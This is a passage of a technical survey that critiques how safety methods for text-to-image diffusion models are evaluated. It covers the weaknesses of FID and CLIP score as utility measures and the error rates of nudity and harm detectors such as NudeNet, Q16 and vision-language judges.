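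## Do FID and CLIP score capture the utility that users lose?

Comparing methods by dominance, utility budget or hypervolume assumes that the utility score is valid. In papers on image models, that score is usually FID or CLIP score on everyday captions. FID can improve even as the images match the user's prompts less well. CLIP score tracks damage to a single model better, but it changes so little that a serious loss can look negligible. Papers also usually compute both scores on prompts unrelated to the unsafe concept, where the damage tends to be smallest.

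### What FID leaves out

FID compares the generated and reference images using only the means ($m$ and $m_w$) and covariances ($C$ and $C_w$) of their Inception-v3 features.

Researchers have known since at least 2018 that the result depends on how many images they use. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, pointed out that FID estimates are biased. The part of FID that measures the squared distance between the means shows why. With $n$ generated and $n_w$ reference images, its expected value is

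$$\|m - m_w\|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(C)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(C_w)}{n_w}$$

so it comes out too high even if the two sets have identical means. The covariance term usually adds much more bias, because 2,048 features have about two million variances and covariances to estimate. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, compared real images with other real images from the same dataset. FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 2.0 with 25,000, although the correct answer is zero in both cases.

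Using the same number of images for every method doesn't fully solve this, because the bias also depends on the model. In the formula above, $\mathrm{Tr}(C)$ is larger for a model whose images vary more. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed an example in which FID reliably ranked two models in the wrong order even with 50,000 samples, which is more than COCO-30k provides. Repeated estimates agreed closely, so small error bars don't show that a ranking is correct. They proposed using the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) instead, which has an unbiased estimator and also compares the skewness of the features.

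FID can't distinguish two sets of images with the same feature mean and covariance, however different the images look. Chen started from random noise and optimised 512 images to match the feature mean and covariance of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for a set of real photographs the same size. A good FID therefore doesn't guarantee good images, although no steering method would produce images like these by accident.

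FID also doesn't measure whether images match their prompts. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that draws a perfect cat whenever the user asks for a dog, and a perfect dog whenever the user asks for a cat. If the test has equal numbers of cat and dog prompts, the model's FID is close to zero.

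### Why the reference photographs matter

Papers on image safety mostly compute FID against COCO photographs, and recent work suggests that this choice affects which images score well. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally improved the images' scores on ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. FID also improved with more steps when the reference set was either of two collections of faces, but it got worse when the reference set was COCO, Flickr30K or ImageNet.

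To explain this, Lee and Pak compared FID with precision, which is high when generated images resemble real ones, and recall, which is high when they cover the full variety of real ones. On the face datasets, FID followed precision more closely than recall. On COCO, recall explained 83% of the variation in FID and precision explained 68%. A steering method that makes images less varied could therefore get a worse FID on COCO even if each image is fine, while a method that spoils details but keeps the variety might not get a noticeably worse FID.

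They attribute the difference to how tightly the reference images cluster in feature space, which statistically explains about 70% of the variation between datasets. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only six datasets, and one of them, MJHQ-30K, is slightly less clustered than COCO, yet FID worked better on it. The evidence that the results depend on the dataset seems stronger, because the dependence persisted when they replaced Inception-v3 with a newer network and when they replaced FID with KID.

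### Why CLIP score misses counts and relations

CLIP score does take the prompt into account, but it represents the whole prompt as a single vector. CLIP learned to produce these vectors by matching each image to its caption among many others. Those captions mostly describe different things, so CLIP can usually find the right one by recognising the objects in the image, such as a dog and a sofa. This training does little to teach it how many dogs there are, or whether the dog is on the sofa or under it.

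*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of this. A model edited for safety left out the yellow beak that one prompt asked for, and drew the wrong number of vases, in the wrong colours, for another. These images got higher CLIP scores than the original model's correct ones.

CLIP score also has a narrow range in practice. In one test, the erasure method AdvUnlearn cut a model's score for correct colours from 0.37 to 0.19 and its score for correct numbers of objects from 0.45 to 0.21, but its CLIP score fell only from 0.31 to 0.29.

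### The illusion of high utility

The main experiment in that paper uses TIFA, a test that checks images by asking questions about them. For a prompt such as "three golden retrievers", the questions might include whether there is a dog, what breed it is and how many there are. A vision-language model answers from the image, and the score is the share of correct answers. TIFA has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. Yousaf and colleagues generated one image per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and with nine safer versions of it. They also used GenEval, which checks for specific objects, colours and counts. Attack success is the average over five sets of unsafe prompts:

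| Model | TIFA ↑ | TIFA, food ↑ | GenEval ↑ | CLIP ×100 ↑ | FID ↓ | Attack success (%) ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76.3 | 84.1 | 60.8 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6 |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 83.5 | 59.8 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2 |
| RECE | 74.8 | 80.2 | 56.2 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1 |
| SLD-medium | 73.9 | 82.3 | 58.4 | 25.5 | 21.85 | 59.8 |
| DES | 71.6 | 71.1 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0 |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 79.4 | 46.7 | 24.6 | 21.69 | 2.5 |
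| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 68.7 | 54.2 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4 |
| MACE | 62.6 | 54.9 | 36.2 | 23.8 | 24.87 | 7.4 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.7 | 58.5 | 39.5 | 22.4 | 32.31 | 35.1 |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 58.1 | 39.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1 |

The headline case is DES, which retrains the model's text encoder so that unsafe prompts get embeddings like those of safe ones. By the usual measures, DES costs almost nothing. FID improves from 17.23 to 16.23, and CLIP score slips from 26.5 to 25.5. But TIFA falls by 6.2% overall and by 13.0 on food prompts. (The paper writes both as percentages, but they are in different units. The overall fall is 4.7 points, or 6.2% of the original score. The fall on food is 13.0 points, or 15.5%.)

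Longer prompts suffer more. On 100 prompts averaging 66 words, DES scored 44.5 and the unmodified model 56.1, with GPT-4o as the judge.

The evidence against FID as a measure of utility is convincing. DES has a better FID than the unmodified model, although it scores worse on both TIFA and GenEval. AdvUnlearn also has a better FID than SLD-medium, although its TIFA score is nearly 11 points lower. A combined score built on FID, such as BEUS, would repeat these errors and count DES as a gain in utility.

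The evidence against CLIP score is weaker than the paper suggests. Apart from a tie between DES and SLD-medium, CLIP score ranks all ten models in the same order as TIFA. Across the table, one point of CLIP score corresponds to about four points of TIFA, so DES's drop of about one point in CLIP score implies a loss of about four TIFA points, close to the actual 4.7. Much of the false impression that DES loses little utility therefore comes from readers treating a one-point drop in CLIP score as trivial.

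CLIP score might still fail to show which prompts get worse results. Yousaf and colleagues report that DES images have CLIP scores of about 0.30 in every category of prompt, including food. But they compare the level of CLIP score with the change in another score. To show that CLIP score missed the damage to food, they would need to compare the DES images' CLIP scores on food prompts with the unmodified model's on the same prompts.

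The losses also don't quite fit the paper's summary, which emphasises counts, attributes and relationships. DES's scores fall most on food and materials. Counting falls by 4.3 points, attributes by 2.2 and spatial relations by 1.2, all less than the average fall.

Yousaf and colleagues call their explanation semantic collapse. Retraining the text encoder pulls the embeddings of harmless prompts closer together, which makes them harder for the image model to distinguish. They measured the spread as the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean. DES reduced this spread to 80% of its original value overall, and to 68% on food prompts. Their method, SAGE, adds two terms to DES's training, one that penalises the loss of spread and another that preserves which prompts are neighbours. Adding only the spread term raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5, which is better evidence for the explanation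 than the correlation alone.

A paper that criticizes existing measures and also introduces a method that does well on the replacement calls for a little caution. In this case, SAGE has the best GenEval, CLIP score and FID of the nine safer models too, so its strong results don't depend on TIFA alone. TIFA and GenEval, the two question-based tests, don't always agree. STEREO scores 6.8 points higher than AdvUnlearn on TIFA but 7.5 points lower on GenEval.

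The table gives less evidence about steering, because SLD-medium is the only run-time method in it. SLD-medium loses just 2.4 points on TIFA but leaves attack success at 60%. Stronger settings of SLD would presumably lose more, but the table doesn't include them.

### Three places where utility can be lost

A steering method can harm a user in at least three different situations:

- **Unrelated prompts.** The user asks for a house, and the picture gets worse although nothing in the request is near the unsafe concept.
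- **Benign prompts close to the unsafe concept.** The user asks for a classical statue or a swimmer, and the method reacts as if the request were for nudity.
- **The harmless part of an unsafe prompt.** The user asks for a nude woman reading by a lake. One method draws a clothed woman reading by the lake, and another draws an empty room.

COCO captions mostly test unrelated prompts. Yousaf and colleagues list evaluations of 12 methods, nine of which used COCO to measure utility. General knowledge tests for language models also mostly use unrelated prompts, while over-refusal tests often use prompts that resemble harmful ones.

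Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built a benchmark called EraseBench for benign prompts close to an erased concept. They erased a concept from Stable Diffusion, generated pictures of similar things, and used CLIP as a classifier to check whether each picture showed what the prompt asked for. These are the shares of recognisable pictures after five methods erased "cat":

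| Method | Cat ↓ | Tiger ↑ | Lynx ↑ | Panther ↑ | House ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| ESD | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| UCE | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| MACE | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Receler | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

With Receler, recognition of tigers falls from 1.0 to 0.27, while recognition of houses stays at 1.0. An evaluation that used only unrelated prompts like "house" would show no difference between the five methods. Receler's result for tigers is by far the worst, but across ten erased objects and animals, four of the five methods reduced recognition of similar things from 85% to 64–66%. UCE kept it at 83%, but was the worst at erasing, with 42% of its pictures still showing the concept it was supposed to remove.

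CLIP can recognise a tiger with a deformed leg, so these figures may understate the damage. Amara and colleagues also showed 11 people 50 pairs of pictures of similar concepts, with one picture in each pair from the original model and one from the UCE version. People tended to prefer the original for overall quality and fewer distortions, but the results were closer to neutral on how well the pictures matched the text.

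EraseBench also has pairs more relevant to safety than cats, such as nudity and the Venus de Milo, bikinis and gymnastics clothing, and fights and boxing. But the results for these pairs combine success at erasing with preservation of similar concepts in a harmonic mean, so a reader can't tell from a combined score of 68 how often the method damaged images of the statue.

EraseBench tested only edited models, so its results don't show how steering methods would perform. There is reason to expect problems, particularly with adaptive methods. SP-Guard steers more strongly when a prompt resembles the unsafe concept, so it interferes less with COCO captions. But a prompt for a classical nude also resembles the unsafe concept, so SP-Guard's good FID on COCO is weak evidence about how it treats such prompts.

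The harmless part of an unsafe prompt gets the least attention, but it matters because many of the users who write these prompts didn't ask for unsafe content. The I2P prompts come from real users, and most are worded innocuously enough to pass a text-toxicity scorer. Many of those users would probably have been happy with the same picture without the nudity.

Among the 12 methods, only STEREO's evaluation measured utility on unsafe prompts, using FID and CLIP score. CLIP score is hard to interpret on these prompts, because an image that correctly leaves out the nudity matches the prompt less well. LPIPS is also hard to interpret, because it counts wanted and unwanted changes alike. TIFA-style questions would work better, because an evaluator could drop the questions about the nudity and keep those about the woman, the book and the lake.

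### Preference scores reward strong guidance

Some researchers have moved from FID and CLIP score to models trained on human choices between images, such as HPSv2 and ImageReward. *Guidance Matters* (2026) found that both tend to give higher scores to images made with a high guidance scale, the setting that controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. For one prompt on Stable Diffusion XL, raising the scale from 5.5 to 20 raised the HPSv2 score from 31.5 to 32.6, although the image became oversaturated. CLIP score showed the same bias. A likely reason is that people tend to like vivid colours, and strong guidance produces them.

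This matters because many new guidance methods strengthen the prompt's pull as a side effect. To separate this effect from real improvement, the paper computes an effective guidance scale. At each denoising step, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the noise estimates with and without the prompt, and let $d$ be the difference between the new method's estimate and the one without the prompt. The effective scale is the length of the part of $d$ that points along $\Delta$, divided by the length of $\Delta$:

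$$\omega^{e} = \frac{|\langle d, \Delta\rangle|}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

Averaging over the steps gives one number, and ordinary guidance at that scale makes a fairer rival.

The most telling test used a method that the researchers designed to exploit the bias. It randomly blanks out words in the prompt and uses the result as an extra signal. On 3,200 prompts, HPSv2 scored its images higher than those from ordinary guidance 67% of the time. That share fell to 47% when ordinary guidance ran at the matched scale. One of the eight methods tested, Z-Sampling, kept a clear advantage after matching, so the correction doesn't erase every difference.

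Raising the guidance scale from 5.5 to about 14 also raised the overall GenEval score, from 55.8% to 59.6%. The paper treats this as the same pitfall, but stronger guidance does make images follow prompts more closely, so the higher score may be correct as a measure of how well images follow prompts. GenEval doesn't measure whether the images are pleasant to look at.

SLD and the methods derived from it change the same noise estimate, so researchers could compute an effective guidance scale for them on benign prompts. Without that check, a steering method could raise its preference score by making harmless pictures more vivid.

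### How well do the scores agree with people?

Koo and colleagues compared automatic scores with human votes on nine image models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.1. The votes came from a public leaderboard, and the scores from 1,000 COCO captions. Nine models make 36 pairs, and the table gives the share of pairs that each score puts in the same order as people do:

| Score | Agreement with people (%) | What it can miss |
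|---|---|---|
| FID | 42 | Whether each image matches its prompt |
| CLIP score | 47 | Counts, attributes and relations |
| cFreD | 67 | Damage to individual images that averages out |
| ImageReward | 81 | Damage from strong guidance |
| HPSv2 | 81 | Damage from strong guidance |

FID and CLIP score were no better than guessing at ranking these models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the best FID, but people ranked it seventh, and FLUX.1 had the worst CLIP score, but people ranked it first. A weighted sum of the two metrics, with weights tuned on COCO, reached only 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

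cFreD is the paper's own proposal. It extends FID by also comparing how image features vary with the prompt. Suppose the prompt is $x = 1$ for a cat and $x = -1$ for a dog, and a single image feature $y$ should equal $x$. A model that swaps the animals produces $-x$. The real and generated features both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so FID is zero. But their covariances with the prompt are 1 and −1, and cFreD adds the squared difference, 4. Its 67% is respectable for a score that needs no human training data, though the researchers tried 43 image networks and 43 text networks before choosing a pair. It also needs a reference image for every prompt, which COCO has and most other prompt sets don't.

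CLIP score fails here despite closely matching TIFA in the earlier table, probably because the two comparisons test different things. The nine models here are all fairly good at following prompts, and their CLIP scores (×100) span only one point, from 30.7 to 31.7. People were probably choosing between them mostly on appearance. The edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 span more than four points, and some badly fail to follow prompts. CLIP score can detect that kind of damage, even if it can't predict which model people prefer when both follow prompts well.

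Steering papers need a score that detects damage to a single model as steering strength increases. A score's agreement with people when comparing different models is only indirect evidence that it can do this, so the preference scores' 81% agreement may not carry over. TIFA is closer to what is needed, but Yousaf and colleagues didn't check its scores against human ratings. They also replaced its original question-answering model with a newer one, so earlier validation may not fully apply. The best support for question-based scores comes from Amara and colleagues, who used a score similar to TIFA called Gecko. On prompts for concepts that the methods were supposed to keep, the Gecko score fell from 77.6 to 74.3 with UCE and to 68.6 with AdvUnlearn, and people preferred the unmodified model's pictures to those from either method. This shows agreement only on the direction of the change, with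 about ten raters per method.

### What FID can still show

FID is still useful for detecting large changes. In the table from Yousaf and colleagues, the three models with an FID above 24 also have the three lowest TIFA scores. SLD-max's rise from 19.4 to 33.9 in Yu and Moon's table is also large enough to be a warning. Small differences deserve much less weight. In the comparison of I2P unsafe rate with FID, SP-Guard did not dominate SLD-weak only because SLD-weak's FID was 0.13 lower, a difference too small to justify choosing SLD-weak.

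FID also measures variation across images, which the other common scores do not. CLIP score, TIFA and the preference models score one image at a time, so a model that drew the same flawless woman for every prompt about a woman could do well on all of them. Its FID would tend to get worse, because its images' features would vary less than those of real photographs. FID also detected the problem with strong guidance in *Guidance Matters*, where raising the guidance scale worsened FID on COCO-30k even as preference scores rose.

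FID measures how much two sets of images differ but doesn't show whether the images have become too similar or too erratic. Reporting precision and recall alongside it would help. On benign prompts, a low FID between the steered and unsteered models' images is also reassuring, provided that both sets are large. *TRCE* makes this comparison for an edited model.

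## How accurate are the judges that count unsafe outputs?

Counts of unsafe outputs depend on software as much as quality scores do. If NudeNet misses a naked figure, the image counts as a success for the steering method, and the results table doesn't show the mistake. In published tests, NudeNet missed a large share of nude images and Q16 missed nearly all of them, while a vision-language judge flagged more violations than people did. The judges also disagree more about some steering methods than others, which is worse for comparisons than an error that affects every method equally.

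### NudeNet and Q16 on generated images

The most direct test comes from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 4,000 images from prompts that ask for nudity and another 4,000 from prompts with that request taken out. They then ran several judges on all 8,000. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of nude images that a judge flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that are nude. Because the two groups are the same size, we can also work out how many clothed images each judge wrongly flagged:

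| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Nude images flagged (%) | Clothed images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 78.31 | 99.58 | 56.86 | 0.2 |
| Q16 | 52.51 | 88.38 | 5.78 | 0.8 |
| CLIP ("nude" or "properly dressed") | 77.92 | 69.54 | 99.40 | 43.5 |
| New classifier | 99.16 | 99.34 | 98.98 | 0.7 |

NudeNet and CLIP have almost the same accuracy but make opposite errors. NudeNet misses 43% of the nude images and flags almost no clothed ones, while CLIP flags nearly every nude image but also 44% of the clothed ones.

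Q16's recall of 5.78% is a good reason not to use it alone to detect nudity, but we can infer little from it about how well Q16 detects violence or hate. Its developers built it to detect inappropriate content in general, and this test covered only nudity. Q16 also did better on real images, with a recall of 39% on photographs from NudeNet's own dataset and 23% on web images like those used to train Stable Diffusion.

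NudeNet's recall was about 50% on both of those sets, so unfamiliarity with generated images can't be its main problem. The main problem may be the definition of nudity. Liu and colleagues counted six exposed body parts (female and male breasts, female and male genitalia, buttocks and anus), and a naked person who is turned away or has crossed arms may show none of them. The labels for the generated images also seem to be based on the prompts, and Stable Diffusion doesn't always draw what the prompt describes, so some of the "missed" images may contain no nudity. The new classifier, which the researchers trained on 32,000 generated images of the same kind, distinguished the two groups almost perfectly. This shows that the groups look different, but the classifier could have relied on bare shoulders or typical poses.

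The precision of 99.58% probably overstates how precise NudeNet is on steered images. Half of the test images came from nude prompts. If only 1% of images were nude, as might happen after strong steering, the same error rates would give a precision of about 70%. The clothed images were probably also easy to classify, since they came from prompts that didn't ask for nudity. Steered images are often borderline, like the images of people in bikinis that SLD's medium setting tended to produce.

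### What a "NudeNet unsafe rate" counts

Recent papers differ in which of NudeNet's body-part labels they count and above what score. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, used three rules in one paper to evaluate TraSCE, a version of negative prompting designed to withstand adversarial prompts. Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, used two more for a method of the same name, which subtracts a steering vector from the activations of FLUX.1 models. EBSG, the method that *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* introduces, has yet another. (A dash means that the paper doesn't specify the detail for that test.)

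| Evaluation | Version | Threshold | What makes an output unsafe | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraSCE, Ring-A-Bell | 2 | 0.45 | Female breast, genitalia or anus | Images |
| TraSCE, three other attack sets | 3.4 | 0.45 | Any breast, genitalia, buttocks or anus | Images |
| TraSCE, FLUX.1 Dev on I2P | – | 0.6 | – | Images |
| SHIFT, nudity | 3.4.2 | 0.6 | Any breast, genitalia, buttocks, anus, feet, armpits or belly | Detections |
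| SHIFT, seven kinds of harm | 3.4.2 | 0.6 | Any of those parts, or a flag from Q16 | Images |
| EBSG | – | 0.8 | – | Images |

Jain and colleagues changed their rule to match the earlier work on each benchmark, and they state that they applied the same rule to every method within a table. This policy is reasonable, but it means rates from different tables can't be compared.

Counting feet, armpits and bellies as nudity makes a large difference to the totals. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet made 605 detections in images from unsteered FLUX.1 Dev, and 406 of them were in a group called "common", which consists of those three parts plus buttocks and anus. So up to two thirds of the reported "nudity" could be bare feet, armpits and bellies. The ranking of methods changes little if we drop the common group from the two nudity tables in *SHIFT*, with only one pair of neighbouring methods swapping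 places in each. On FLUX.1 Schnell, SHIFT cuts detections by about 83% whether the common group is included (from 612 to 105) or not (from 200 to 34).

It is also unclear whether the totals count images or detections. Jain and colleagues report the same 605 for the unsteered model, and identical rows for several other methods, but describe the numbers as images. Konovalova and colleagues, who took the numbers from an earlier paper, describe them as detections. The two aren't interchangeable, because one image can contain several detections. TraSCE's total is only 10, with none in the common group. If Jain and colleagues scored it with their own six-part list, which leaves out feet, armpits and bellies, some of its advantage over the other methods comes from the narrower definition.

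For harms other than nudity, the SHIFT evaluation flags an image if either detector fires. This catches harm that one detector misses, but it also combines their false alarms, so a picture of a barefoot person can count as "hate" or "illegal activity". The reported rate for hate fell from 33.8% to 8.4%, but part of that drop could come from covering people up, because SHIFT steers against all seven harms at once, including sexual content. If the same rule were applied to nudity, the two detectors together would catch at most 63% of nude images, based on their recalls in Liu and colleagues' test.

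Detector settings don't explain every conflict between papers. On the 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts, the TraSCE paper reports an unsafe rate of 17.7% for the erasure method UCE at a threshold of 0.45, while the EBSG paper reports 89.9% at 0.8. A higher threshold can only lower the rate for a given set of images, so it can't explain the higher rate in the EBSG paper. The two papers' rates for the unsteered model are much closer (95.7% and 87.1%), which suggests that the teams ran UCE differently.

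Some papers also report results by body part, which at least lets readers exclude the parts they consider harmless. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) does this for an erasure method on the I2P prompts and concludes from counts near zero that the method removes nudity comprehensively. Even if NudeNet misses 43% of nude images, counts near zero are good evidence that few remain, but some could easily have gone undetected.

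### Different judges on the same images

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* rescored its own images with the older detectors. Its main judge is Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model that gives each image one of four labels: full violation, partial, safe or not relevant. For nudity, "partial" includes swimwear and people who are topless but wear something below, and "not relevant" means that the image contains no person. The researchers ran NudeNet on the nudity images and Q16 on the images for six other harms, so every image had two judges but none had all three. Here are some of the nudity results, in percent:

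| Method | P4D: NudeNet | P4D: VLM, full | P4D: VLM, no person | MMA: NudeNet | MMA: VLM, full | MMA: VLM, no person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 88.7 | 74.2 | 0.7 | 87.1 | 63.8 | 0.3 |
| RECE | 13.9 | 1.3 | 28.5 | 46.7 | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| SLD-max | 71.5 | 25.8 | 6.6 | 82.2 | 46.1 | 4.9 |
| SAFREE | 29.1 | 21.2 | 7.9 | 32.4 | 20.2 | 4.4 |
| SAFREE + SGF | 6.0 | 25.8 | 4.0 | 12.5 | 18.6 | 3.8 |
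| EBSG | 9.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 42.5 | 15.4 | 0.4 |

On P4D, SLD-max and SAFREE + SGF have the same rate of full nudity according to the vision-language judge, but NudeNet flags SLD-max twelve times as often as SAFREE + SGF. The top-ranked method also depends on the judge. EBSG has the best score on all four nudity sets by the paper's main safety measure, the share of images labelled safe or partial. NudeNet ranks SAFREE + SGF first on all four, and on MMA-Diffusion it also ranks plain SAFREE ahead of EBSG.

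The paper's main explanation is that NudeNet counts ruined images as safe. This fits RECE on Ring-A-Bell, where NudeNet flags only 9% of the images and the vision-language judge finds no person in 46%. But it doesn't explain SAFREE + SGF on P4D, where only 4% of images lack a person. Different definitions of nudity don't explain that result either, since the vision-language judge uses the more lenient one and still reports four times as much nudity as NudeNet. Either NudeNet misses many nude images at a threshold of 0.8, or the vision-language judge overcounts.

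The main score also mixes safety with utility, because it penalizes images without a person, which fail the user but aren't unsafe. RECE gets 54% on Ring-A-Bell, against 96% for EBSG, although RECE has no full violations there and EBSG has 2.5%. The paper also gives four separate rates, which are more useful than the combined score.

Q16 changes the rankings for other harms. EBSG has the best main score for all six, but the lowest Q16 rate for only three: shocking content, harassment and hate. The most extreme reversal is for self-harm, where SLD-max has both the lowest Q16 rate (13%) and the worst main score (5%). SLD-max may have avoided depicting self-harm by drawing something irrelevant, which would lower both numbers.

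### When a high correlation is not enough

Q16 did much better in tests by Na and colleagues, who introduced safe text embedding guidance. Its results for violence had a correlation of 0.943 with GPT-4o's. This is encouraging because two quite different judges are unlikely to agree so closely by chance, and because violence is closer to what Q16 was built for.

However, two judges' scores can be highly correlated because they agree on which methods fail, even if they disagree on which of the rest is safest. In the EBSG study, which used both judges to score violence images from eight models, the correlation between the Q16 rate and the share of images that fail the main safety score is about 0.83. Most of that correlation comes from the unsteered model and UCE, which do badly under both judges. Among the other six models, the correlation is about −0.4, though with 60 prompts per model that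 negative value could easily be noise.

### Checks against people

Few papers compare their judge with human labels. The EBSG study did, with 20 volunteers who sorted 400 images into the judge's four categories. The researchers kept the 328 images with at least three votes and used the majority label. The vision-language judge matched it on 62% of them, or 83% if "safe" and "partial" count as one category. With those two merged, agreement was 93% for sexual content and 90% for violence, but only 70% for harassment, which often depends on what the people in a picture seem to intend.

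The judge mostly erred by overcounting violations. It found 32 of the 34 images that people considered full violations, but it also put that label on another 53, and people had called 51 of those safe or partial. It labeled 26% of the images full violations, while people labeled 10%. NudeNet seems to undercount, but averaging the two wouldn't reliably give the right answer.

A second check tested the vision-language judge on 672 pairs of images from MJ-Bench, a public test for image judges. The judge had to pick the safer image in each pair. It was right 95% of the time when it picked one, but it rated more than half of the pairs as ties.

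Neither check settles the dispute over SAFREE + SGF, because people labelled only images from the unsteered model, SAFREE and EBSG. The study also doesn't report agreement for each method separately, so it can't show whether the judge is more lenient towards one of them. The volunteers worked from a short version of the judge's instructions. Their agreement shows that the judge applies those instructions fairly well, but people who define "partial" nudity differently might still reject its results.

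People also disagree with each other. Joad and colleagues found that three labelers split on about 11% of refusals. Even so, a small human check takes little effort. To measure how often SHIFT removed hats, glasses and smiles, Konovalova and colleagues had two people label 120 images per object without knowing which came from the steered model. The same procedure would work for nudity, which the paper measured with NudeNet alone.

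### Steering with the detector that does the scoring

Some steering methods push the half-finished image in whatever direction lowers a detector's score. If the same detector later counts the unsafe images, a low rate may mean that the images contain less nudity, or that they contain nudity in a form the detector doesn't recognise.

Jain and colleagues tested this kind of guidance as an alternative to their own steering step. Each row below adds one form of guidance to the same negative prompt, and NudeNet counts the unsafe images in three versions of Ring-A-Bell, which have prompts of different lengths:

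| Added guidance | Longest prompts (%) ↓ | Medium (%) ↓ | Shortest (%) ↓ | FID ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.89 | 28.42 | 34.74 | 18.33 |
| CLIP | 13.82 | 23.40 | 24.46 | 19.82 |
| NudeNet | 7.44 | 10.63 | 19.14 | 51.67 |
| TraSCE's steering step | 10.63 | 10.63 | 13.82 | 18.45 |

NudeNet guidance cuts the unsafe rate by roughly half or more on every set, but FID nearly triples. The paper describes its unsafe rate as lower than that of TraSCE's step, but this is true only for the longest prompts. The two tie on the medium prompts, and NudeNet guidance is worse on the shortest, even though it steers with the same model that judges its images. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement is real. Scoring the same images with an unrelated judge, or having people look at a hundred of them, would help show whether the images are safer or only score better with NudeNet.

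Partial overlap between the judge and the steering method poses a milder version of this risk. Q16 is built on CLIP, so it isn't fully independent of a method guided by CLIP similarity. Using the judge to choose test prompts also causes problems. The EBSG study tested each I2P harm on the 60 prompts with the highest Q16 scores. Some of those prompts probably scored high by luck, so their Q16 rates would tend to fall on a second run even without steering.

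### Judges can get worse as steering gets stronger

A tradeoff curve assumes that the judge works equally well at every strength. The rescored images from SLD's four settings suggest otherwise. These are the percentages that each judge considered nude, using only the "full" label for the vision-language model:

| SLD setting | P4D: VLM | P4D: NudeNet | UnlearnDiff: VLM | UnlearnDiff: NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
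| Weak | 74.2 | 88.1 | 31.0 | 59.9 |
| Medium | 66.9 | 86.1 | 16.9 | 51.4 |
| Strong | 40.4 | 77.5 | 8.5 | 46.5 |
| Max | 25.8 | 71.5 | 6.3 | 42.3 |

On P4D, moving SLD from weak to max removes 65% of the unsafe images according to the vision-language judge, but only 19% according to NudeNet. The ratio between the two judges' rates also grows from weak to max on the other nudity sets. This is probably because stronger steering turns full nudity into partial nudity, and NudeNet may still flag an exposed breast that the other judge labels partial. Both judges could be working as intended, since more images would fall between their two definitions. The choice of judge therefore determines whether SLD's tradeoff curve looks steep or almost flat.

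Extreme steering strengths can damage an image so badly that the judge counts it as safe. The EBSG study shows examples in which strong guidance reduced the image to noise, and NudeNet labelled it safe because there was no body to detect. A curve based on NudeNet would show such a setting as a success, unless a utility score measured on the same prompts revealed the damage.

A common way to count refusals is to search for phrases such as "I cannot". In one steering experiment, a keyword classifier agreed with an independent judge only 60% of the time at strength 10 and 50% at strength 20, which is the agreement a coin flip would give for a yes-or-no label. Strong steering can make a model repeat a refusal phrase in the middle of nonsense, or avoid the question without using any of the listed phrases. A check on unsteered answers would reveal neither problem, so a judge needs testing at the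 strongest setting that a paper reports.

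## Can judge errors be corrected, and when do they reverse a comparison?

Researchers can correct an unsafe rate if they know how often the judge misses unsafe outputs and how often it flags safe ones. When those two error rates are the same for every method, the correction changes the size of the differences between methods but never their order. But if the judge misses a larger share of one method's unsafe outputs than another's, the method that looks safer may be less safe, and a correction that assumes equal error rates won't reveal this.

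### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Let $\theta$ be the true unsafe rate, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of unsafe outputs it flags) and $q_0$ its specificity (the share of safe outputs it passes). The judge flags some outputs correctly and others by mistake, so the flagged rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta) = (1-q_0) + J\theta, \qquad J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$$

The quantity $J$ is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags outputs at random. Solving for $\theta$ gives

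$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{J}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges.

In Liu and colleagues' test, NudeNet had a sensitivity of 0.569, and its precision implies a specificity of 0.9976, so $J$ is 0.567. If NudeNet flags 10% of a method's images, the corrected rate is (0.10 − 0.0024)/0.567, or about 17%.

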